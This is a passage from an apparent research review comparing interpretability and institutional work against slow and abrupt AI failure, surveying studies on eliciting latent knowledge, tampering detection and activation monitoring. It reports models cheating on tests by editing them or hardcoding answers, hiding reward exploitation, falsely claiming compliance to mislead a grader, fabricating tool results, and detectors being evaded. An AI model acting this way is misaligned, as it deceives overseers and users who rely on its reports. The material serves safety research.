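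His historical evidence includes the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organize than earlier workers. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

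The criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* spends little time on strikes, social movements or open conflict, which could change the outcome a great deal. But it does discuss regulation, redistribution and checks between the economy, culture and the state, and argues that these can fail or backfire. It also predicts that AI-equipped security forces could detect and stop unrest before it becomes effective. On uneven change, it argues that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may become less powerful than the countries that don't.

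The historical cases don't clearly favor either side. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also warns of survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape one created by systems more capable than people. He accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. If he is right, an uninterrupted slide into powerlessness is less likely, but a revolt that comes late or fails would not restore control.

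Jedlička observes that when companies lay people off, the true cause matters less than whom the public blames. If he is right about how people react, evidence from inside models could matter in a way that neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues consider. Proof that a company's own model had predicted harm to its customers would give an angry public a clear target, but it might also direct that anger at one company while its competitors carried on as before.

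## The case for interpretability as a partial hedge

The first two positions may each be right about a different kind of failure. The third position is therefore that interpretability is worth investing in as a hedge, because it helps in some futures but not others and nobody knows which future is coming.

Some support for this view comes from inside the institutional camp. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks which solutions would help against many threats. One of his candidates is research on how language models go from imitating agents in their training data to having goals of their own. He thinks this research would probably help against threats ranging from scheming models to gradual disempowerment, and notes that few rigorous studies of models' internals address this question. Neel Nanda, who leads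 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that safety needs "a portfolio of different things", though he was concerned with whether a system might be sabotaging people.

### How uncertain researchers are

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated the probability of five scenarios, one of which was Part I of *What failure looks like*. The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each scenario and 20 percent for "other scenarios". Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, but 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the options. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

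These answers are six years old, and the scenarios don't match the four cases, because a Part I failure might or might not be visible inside a model. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, polled 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. It has no comparable breakdown by scenario, but its organizers report broad agreement in the attendees' memos that preparing for several futures matters more than predicting one. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that the invitations favored one cluster of views, which he guessed makes up about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

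In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the convincing scenarios for gradual loss of control either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite technically aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks people can respond to slow problems as they emerge, which is a reason to leave much of the work until later.

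Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a reason to look outside the models. A sudden loss of control starts with one very capable system, so most precautions belong in its development. A gradual loss involves many agents and feedback between them, and it starts with generally capable AI, which people want, so most precautions have to come later, in how societies use it. Chin cites the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost $1 trillion in market value. The market recovered within half an hour, so the crash illustrates harmful interaction better than lasting loss of control. Chin assigns no probabilities, and a funder can't decide how to divide a budget from the classification alone.

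### What the institutional remedies need from models

Three of the ways Kulveit and colleagues propose to preserve human influence depend directly on how AI systems behave: giving people AI delegates that represent them faithfully, monitoring how deployed systems influence their users, and requiring AI systems to produce outputs that people can understand. If these remedies require access to models' internals, people who favor institutional solutions have their own reason to fund interpretability.

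The case for interpretability is strongest for **faithful delegates**, which might bargain over a client's rent or advise her how to vote. Testers can check a delegate's behavior by giving it negotiations in which they know what the client wants. But the delegate could pass every test and still favor its developer in the one negotiation where the developer has a lot to lose. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that alignment concerns what a model optimizes for, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. That is plausible, but present interpretability tools can't fully establish alignment either, since they could miss a hidden loyalty.

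A more modest aim is to reduce the user's uncertainty about an AI system's bias, which is how far its choices depart from what the user wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) uses "mean alignment" for the average bias and "interpretability" for how uncertain the user remains about it. When the system is free to choose its actions, the square of the average bias trades off one for one against this remaining uncertainty.

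Suppose the harm to a client equals the square of the bias. A delegate that always asks for 3 units too little does 9 units of harm. A delegate that is equally likely to lean 3 units either way has an average bias of zero, but its expected harm is also 9. If the client could find out which way the second delegate leans, she could limit what it may agree to. Knowing more about a delegate can therefore be as valuable as having a better one on average. But the paper counts both behavioral tests and probes as ways to learn about bias, so this result does not specifically support reading internals.

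People also disagree about how much a faithful representative would achieve. Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), argues that the problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a competitive, aligned representative while they still had power to use. The representative could invest their money and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company. He would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models and attach probes to them, with third parties checking that the access was real. A commenter asked what a representative could do for a worker who had already been replaced by robots and had nothing left to bargain with.

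*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) replies to the proposal. Firms and states would have representatives too, and could pay for more computation. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large corporation because the corporation also relies on human brains. A cheap personal model is less likely to outwit an expensive corporate one. Corporate AI systems could also share information and plans easily, while the representatives of millions of individuals would have to reconcile different goals. Kulveit still expects personal representatives to help somewhat, but he thinks people also need a state that is aligned with empowering its citizens. If he is right, verifying every representative would solve only part of the problem.

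**Monitoring influence on users** depends mainly on information from outside the model. The support company could randomly assign customers to its agent or to human staff, then call both groups two months later. Comparing the groups would show how the agent's effect on customers differed from that of human staff, even if nothing in the agent's activations represented that effect. A probe might help explain the difference, and it could run on every conversation, while follow-up calls are slow and expensive. But the company would still need the calls to check whether the probe's readings matched what happened to customers.

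**Understandable outputs** fall between the two. If an AI system drafts a tax law, legislators can test whether they understand it by applying it to cases and looking for loopholes. They don't need to know how the system arrived at the wording. But someone refused a loan by a bank's AI needs to know the actual reason, and a clear explanation could be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a language model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached its answer. Examining the model's internals could in principle provide a check on its explanation, but according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), interpretability methods that work on commercial models extract individual features and do not explain decisions.

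### The hedge in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows what the hedge argument depends on. Suppose 30 percent of the total risk comes from abrupt failure, 30 percent from slow failure that some model represents, and 40 percent from slow failure that no single model represents. A funder can spend the same budget on interpretability or on institutional work, such as better regulation.

| Kind of failure | Share of all risk | Removed by interpretability | Removed by institutional work |
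|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 30% | 10% of it, or 3.0 points | 0% of it, or 0 points |
| Slow, a model represents it | 30% | 3% of it, or 0.9 points | 5% of it, or 1.5 points |
| Slow, no model represents it | 40% | 0% of it, or 0 points | 5% of it, or 2.0 points |
| All | 100% | 3.9 points | 3.5 points |

Interpretability removes more total risk than institutional work does, but over three quarters of that reduction is in the risk of abrupt failure. For slow failure alone, institutional work removes almost four times as much risk as interpretability. A funder could therefore have good reason to support interpretability and still be wrong to call it a remedy for slow failure.

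The ranking is also fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Interpretability | Institutional work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 points of risk move from abrupt failure to slow failure that no model represents | 3.6 | 3.65 |
| Interpretability removes 8% of abrupt failure, not 10% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Institutional work removes 7% of slow failure that no model represents, not 5% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
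| Firms ignore what interpretability reveals about slow failure | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within a few percentage points. A 3-point change is enough to reverse the ranking here, and researchers' estimates for a single scenario in the 2020 survey differed by far more than that. Someone who largely agreed with Davidson might assign 45 percent to abrupt failure and 45 percent to slow failure that a model represents, and interpretability would then come out ahead by about 5.9 points to 2.8.

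Splitting the money between the two fields makes sense when returns diminish. Suppose a second budget in the same field achieves half as much as the first. Two budgets for interpretability then remove about 5.9 points of risk, while one budget for each field removes about 7.4. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to split. If a second budget achieved as much as the first, a funder who believed the original figures should spend both on interpretability.

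David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has given practical reasons to expect something like this. He thinks the risk of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, is still underfunded in absolute terms. Gradual disempowerment is a much less "shovel-ready" field, so it probably could not absorb a large budget quickly. He adds that the two kinds of work may need different skills, so moving a skilled interpretability researcher into institutional work could waste much of what she knows.

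### Whether a hedge can justify anything

Almost every project would pay off in some imaginable future. A company could defend flood insurance for a hilltop warehouse on the grounds that nobody can rule out a flood, but the money spent on it would no longer be available for fire alarms. Kulveit made a similar point about the 2026 survey, which let respondents ask for more resources for every risk. He noted that if the total is fixed, a consistent answer has to give some risks less.

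Defenders of the hedge can reply that it has to meet conditions that the flood insurance does not. They must be able to name the failures it covers, explain how it would reduce them, and say what evidence would change their minds. Interpretability meets these conditions, at least in principle, for slow failures that a model represents. If researchers repeatedly looked for knowledge of these failures in models that should have it and found none, the 3 percent in the example should fall toward zero. The hedge argument gives no reason to fund single-model interpretability for slow failures that no model represents.

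Interpretability must also be compared with methods that need fewer resources. The Singapore Consensus describes the research frontier as developing scalable techniques that find and fix flaws better than black-box methods do. If a follow-up call reveals the same problem as a probe, finding that problem should not count in favor of interpretability.

The calculation should also include the harm interpretability might do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* warns that wrong or incomplete interpretations could create false confidence, and that the resources needed to understand models may grow faster than the models' capabilities. In the example, if a clean report on every model reassured regulators so much that slow failure between models became 2 percent worse, interpretability's total would fall from 3.9 to 3.1 points, below the total for institutional work.

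The field's recent progress mostly supports the figure for abrupt failure. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* said interpretability had not yet enabled uses such as catching misaligned systems that try to pass safety tests. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* listed detecting hidden behavior and removing dangerous capabilities among interpretability's concrete applications. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models in favor of work it can test on today's systems. Such tests could also show whether interpretability tools detect a failing proxy, but catching a deceptive model does not establish that they do.

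Interpretability might also help people predict which failures to expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question how it could improve estimates of the likelihood of different threats. If researchers found that models often represent the gap between a proxy and its purpose, funders would have reason to give more weight to the failures that interpretability can reveal.

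### What divides the three positions

The disagreement comes down to seven questions.

1. **Can researchers read a model's knowledge that a measure misleads?** The first position depends on this, and so does the 3 percent in the example.
2. **Can they track changes in a model's dispositions across versions?** A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way. If they can, reviewers have a chance of catching a slow drift.
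3. **Can harm arise between agents that each look harmless?** The more often it does, the stronger the institutional case.
4. **What have audits of recommender systems explained?** These systems have optimized proxies such as clicks for years, so their history offers a test outside the laboratory.
5. **Does reliance on a few models widen what one analysis covers?** A flaw found in one widely used model might affect thousands of firms.
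6. **Do firms and governments act on what they learn?** If they rarely do, better tools will help little.
7. **Does research funding neglect slow and systemic risk?** If it does, the next budget may achieve more in institutional work, even for a funder who thinks interpretability valuable.

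## Can a model's knowledge that a measure misleads be read?

In the first two of the four cases, a model has information that people lack about the gap between a proxy and the real goal. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but does not output.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem using an imaginary high-security vault with a diamond inside. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't work out how to operate it, so an AI system does. The system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that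 lead to such videos.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video looks fine in both cases. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the model could hardly predict correctly what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering in some way. Whether the diamond is still there is also easy to understand, so an honest answer to that question would let people reject the plan without knowing how the theft works.

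The video is a proxy for the diamond's safety, just as a closed ticket is a proxy for a solved problem. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because the system may learn to fool those too, as in Christiano's 2021 story.

### Why a probe may learn what people believe

The most obvious remedy is to add a component, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, that answers questions using the model's internal computations. Developers train the reporter on simple situations in which people know the right answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in complicated ones.

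Two different reporters would do equally well in this training if people judged every example correctly. A direct translator converts what the model represents into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people misjudge some training examples, the human simulator gets the better score because it reproduces their mistakes.

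The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describe one strategy. It starts from two worlds in which the camera shows the same picture, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. Sensitivity alone would not make the answers true, since a reporter could vary them in ways unrelated to the diamond.

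A probe is a very simple reporter, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose the support company's staff read 1,000 closed tickets and label each one solved or unsolved. The agent's activations might encode both whether the customer got help and whether the conversation looks as if they did. If the two agree on all 1,000 tickets, the staff can't tell from the labels which one the probe has learned to read. Phoning the customers would produce better labels, but only for the kinds of tickets that the company followed up.

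Recent experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't label reliably. Some learn from easy labeled examples, and others look for consistent patterns without any labels. In one test, the methods could sort political statements by whether they were true or by which side they favored. The instructions specified truth, but most methods sorted by political leaning, which stood out more in the model's activations. Many were also as confident about political opinions as about solutions to math problems.

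No method reliably handled all the difficulties in the study, which used two Llama models from 2024. Canavan and colleagues also point out that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

### A benchmark for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) turned the vault example into an experiment. It introduced four datasets that include cases of measurement tampering, where several measurements all look good although the outcome they are meant to track did not happen. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A detector may be trained on all the measurements, but not on the true outcomes of the untrusted examples.

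The score, known as AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Most of the later studies also use AUC. A detector trained on the true answers shows how well any method could be expected to do.

In the table, the third column is the AUC with which the underlying model predicted whether all the measurements would look good.

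| Collection | Outcome and measurements | Predicting the measurements | Detecting the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in the vault after a short program runs, measured by shine, hardness and printed name | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the simple methods |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story reaches its profit target, measured by the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | 0.91 | Looking for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect |
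| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits, measured by three traits of the edited text | 0.75 | The best technique beat the simple methods but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct, measured by five to ten test cases | 0.80 | No technique closed much of the gap to the ceiling |

The simplest detectors were trained on the trusted examples in the hope that they would also work on other examples. On the stories, some of these detectors did worse than guessing because they ranked fake successes above real ones.

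The better techniques relied on distinctive features of tampering. If the bank's website shows the profit and the transaction records don't, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize examples with conflicting measurements and applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed. Another technique found the direction in the activations that best predicts good measurements, removed it, and trained a probe on what was left. That probe had to rely on some other difference between the examples, which might be whether the good outcome was real.

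It is unclear how close these techniques came to the ceiling on the vault, because none came close according to the paper's text, but four did according to its summary table. The benchmark is also old. Its models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples instead of waiting for a model to attempt it. Function correctness is still instructive because even the detector trained on the true answers did badly there, which means the model may not have contained the missing knowledge.

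### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to its value and latent for everyone else. In their example, an AI system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. The developers can't observe the sunshine, so they can't base the system's reward directly on it.

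The theorem relies on several definitions.

- An answer is truthful if it matches the world.
- An answer is honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable.
- A system is robustly capable if it acts optimally however the situation changes.
- A training strategy is indifferent if it may produce any of the systems that are robustly capable in the training situations.
- An evaluation simulator answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. It generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human.

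Friedl and colleagues first prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information gives true answers whenever it is honest. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest system by rewarding true answers.

Two further results limit that hope. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn the pattern behind them, every robustly capable system becomes an evaluation simulator. An indifferent strategy may still produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations.

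The second result holds because the evaluator's best guess is the truth in every training situation, so an honest system and an evaluation simulator give equally good answers and earn the same reward. A strategy that judges systems only by their rewards therefore does not favor either one. Their answers differ only after training, in a situation where the evaluator would be wrong.

The support company would have this problem if it rewarded its agent for honest reports and had a manager check them against the log. No matter how careful the manager was, an agent with perfect scores might still report dishonestly on a ticket where the log was misleading.

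The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible after perfect feedback, but not how likely it is. Real training probably favors some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones, but nobody has shown whether honest reporting is usually simpler. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI system acts optimally in every situation, which no real system does, and that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it is likely to be in practice.

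Friedl and colleagues do not cover strategies that look inside the system, and they suggest interpretability-based feedback for future work. But a probe can have the same problem. If researchers choose a probe only because it gives the right answers on easy tickets, it may still track what the manager would believe. It helps somewhat that the probe must be a simple function of the activations, and that researchers can change those activations to see whether the behavior changes.

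*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model under oversight of varying strength, in the hope that it learns to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This gives the model more evidence about how evaluators differ, but nobody can include an ideal evaluator in the training, so the method still depends on the model generalizing as its developers hope.

### A model that knew it was exploiting its reward

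Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports the closest test of a model that conceals such knowledge. The test is the exercise Amodei described, in which several teams found the planted flaw. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for research.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its flaw. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some preferences were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this. It was pursuing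 a score it knew was a bad guide to what people want, much as in the first of the four cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew of its strange habits as flaws in reward models, not just list them. Agents that could use a natural language autoencoder, the tool described earlier that turns activations into text, found the root cause even without access to the model's training data. In earlier work, success had depended crucially on that access.

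In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the text descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions labeled the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, since they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting that habit to the others.

This is good evidence that researchers can sometimes read such knowledge, but weaker evidence that reading is the best way to get it. Agents that could search only the first set of training documents found the fictitious study almost immediately. The text descriptions gave them no further advantage in this and did not significantly increase the number of strange habits they found. A version of the tool trained on a later layer named individual habits but never mentioned reward models, so investigators who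 used only that layer would have missed the main point.

The test was also favorable because the researchers had taught the model about the flaws in plain English. A support agent may learn from its rewards that a silent customer counts as a success without ever reading a sentence that says so. That knowledge could be much harder to put into words.

### Catching a coding agent that cheats on its tests

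Passing a set of tests is a proxy for writing a correct program, and a coding agent can pass by deleting the test that its program fails. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent could edit the tests in some problems, while in others it could only cheat within its own program, for example by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected answers. Another AI model labeled the attempts that looked suspicious or passed the tests, and a person who checked 305 of the labels agreed with 97 percent of them.

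The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a cheating attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem.

| Detector | All problems | Tests editable | Tests not editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Qwen3-8B to act as a monitor | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations while the agent writes | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
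| Activations after a question about honesty and a fixed "Yes" | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Activations while the agent writes, plus file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Reading activations detected cheating far better than prompting the model when the agent could edit the tests, but hardly better when it couldn't. More surprisingly, counting simple features of the code in the finished files did almost exactly as well as reading activations, though it took about a millisecond and used no language model. Combining the two methods worked best, catching 99 percent of the cheating while raising false alarms on 1 percent of honest attempts.

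At that error rate, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false when cheating is rare. About a fifth of the attempts in the test set involved cheating, because the instructions told the agent to make the tests pass by any means necessary. In 10,000 such attempts, the detector would catch 1,980 of 2,000 cheats and raise 80 false alarms, so about 4 percent of its alarms would be false. When Jiang and colleagues removed the encouragement to cheat on problems with protected tests, the cheating rate fell to about 1 percent. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, in 10,000 of these attempts it would catch 99 of 100 cheats and raise 99 false alarms, so half of its alarms would be false.

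The choice of labels also determined what the detectors learned. Jiang and colleagues trained some of them to recognize only cheating that worked, where the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, these detectors had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for recognizing any attempt to cheat, successful or not, and most did worse than guessing. A company that labels only the tickets that customers later complained about could make the same mistake, since its probe might learn to recognize customers who complain.

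Jiang and colleagues also used their detector in training, though Amodei and Olah had warned that this might teach a model to evade it. They subtracted a multiple of the detector's score from the agent's reward. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and the agent produced several times as many honest passing solutions. With the weakest penalty, the share stayed at 81 percent because cheating could still earn more reward than failing honestly.

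The detector remained accurate during this training, but the AUC of a detector that used only the words in the files fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the agent learned to cheat without the telltale comments. This is a better result for interpretability than one would expect from the warnings. However, the training lasted at most 360 steps, and a small model trained so briefly may not find evasions that a more capable one would.

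Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers to tell the two apart, then tested them on versions with mixed training. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments, the monitor's F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of reward hacking cases caught, ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. This design makes the results harder to interpret, because a classifier trained to tell which version wrote an answer may partly detect the fine-tuning rather than the cheating.

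### Turning activations into text

A company with a failing proxy may not know what to train a probe to find, but a natural language autoencoder can describe a model's activations in text without being given a target. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers looked at a task whose instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The text descriptions of its activations presented the false line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one.

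In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B office tasks it could not complete because a necessary tool was broken. The model sometimes made up a result without disclosing this. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as made up. The support agent that reports a refund as paid would be doing much the same thing. However, scores on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to compare versions of the autoencoder.

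The tool can also miss what a model states openly in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random points in each transcript, looking for signs that it knew it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the possibility in writing. On one set, though, the model's writing revealed the suspicion more often than the tool did, because the 50 points seldom fell on the short relevant passage.

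Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are usually right about the theme of a text but often wrong about details. For example, a description of a text on Korean historical records may name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several points in a transcript are more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague.

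It is easy to check a description for errors about the text, but not for errors about what the model was thinking. The tool's training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation, and does not directly reward truth about the text or the model's thinking. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the tools for Claude models score between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares lists of numbers and does not measure whether the description is true. A description could identify an activation without accurately describing what it represents, just as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing its contents.

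There is some evidence for this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a similar tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but ordinary probes were better at classifying the same activations. However, in another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, replacing a reward for even numbers with a penalty. When they converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own, the model gave more odd numbers. At least some of the description's content was therefore connected to the model's behavior, though this experiment was sensitive to small changes in its setup.

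Activation oracles are models that answer specific questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on tests of model auditing. A company could ask one whether a model's activations indicate that a customer gave up, but the question also hints to the oracle which answer would sound plausible.

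*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and made up details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing the text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* has since reported modest but significant improvements from better training data.

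### Reading compared with asking

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking is a reasonable baseline for monitoring when computing time is not limited, although probes did substantially better with enough training data. This result doesn't establish how often reading a model's activations reveals something that asking would not.

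Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings. The model answered first from the text, and then from descriptions of a few of its own activations on the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. The small model's activations evidently held information that it could not report when it answered from the text.

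But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either from the text alone. This matters for the second of the four cases, in which a model represents the gap and nobody asks about it. Before buying tools to read its agent's activations, the support company could give the transcripts to a stronger model and ask which customers gave up. This might fail if the transcripts lacked the necessary facts, but then the agent may not know them either.

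Models can also often recognize a bad proxy when asked about it in general terms. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers asked a coding model multiple-choice questions about tricks such as making a program report success whatever happens. The model identified them as reward hacks both before and after the training that changed its behavior. When asked about its own conduct, it tended to rationalize, more so after the training.

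Reading a model's activations is therefore most valuable when the model has a reason to answer falsely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model answering a question can look back over the whole transcript and draw conclusions it had not reached at the time, so an activation recorded during the task is better evidence of what the model represented when it acted. This matters for deciding whether a model deceived someone, but matters less to a company that only wants to know whether its customers got help, because a conclusion the model drew afterwards would serve just as well.

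### One ticket and a million tickets

Suppose the support company has a probe that detects tickets closed without a solution, with the error rates that Jiang and colleagues found for their best detector. The company closes a million tickets in a year, and the probe flags 108,000 of them. From the error rates, the company can work out that customers gave up on about 100,000 tickets, because the probe would catch 99,000 of those and wrongly flag 9,000 of the other 900,000. This gives the company important information that its weekly reports left out, provided it keeps phoning enough customers to confirm that the error rates still hold.

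The agent may never receive the information it would need to work out the effects of 100,000 people giving up. It processes one conversation at a time, and the effects depend on what customers, managers and competitors do later. Some customers may stop asking for help with anything. Others may move to a rival, or find that the rival has copied the same agent. If the number of open tickets falls far enough, the company may close the telephone line that some customers depended on.

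Someone could ask a capable model what would happen if a company closed a million tickets this way, and its forecast might be good. But the model would be answering a new question from general knowledge, so the forecast would not be a reading of something the support agent already represented while it closed a ticket.

Activations may not even contain much about how the same model would act in slightly different circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of questions in which a mark indicated the right answer, then one in which it indicated a wrong answer. They used a tool that describes activations to try to tell whether the mark had caused the model's mistakes. Their improvements to the tool did not help with this, although they helped on most other tests. They also cite a study in which several ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting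 whether a changed prompt would change a model's behavior. If activations contain so little about what the model itself would have done, there is little reason to expect them to contain information about what a million customers will do.

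## Can changes in a model's dispositions be tracked across versions?

Reviewers who can't tell from one model what effects a million closed tickets have might still notice that each new version of the support agent gives up on customers a little sooner. They can track this change in disposition inside the model only if training on a proxy causes a lasting internal change, and if they can distinguish that change from the many harmless differences between versions.

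### What competing for an audience does to a model

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it. A second method also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches.

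Audience approval is a proxy here, because an inaccurate pitch can win. The table gives the results of the second method on products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
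| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

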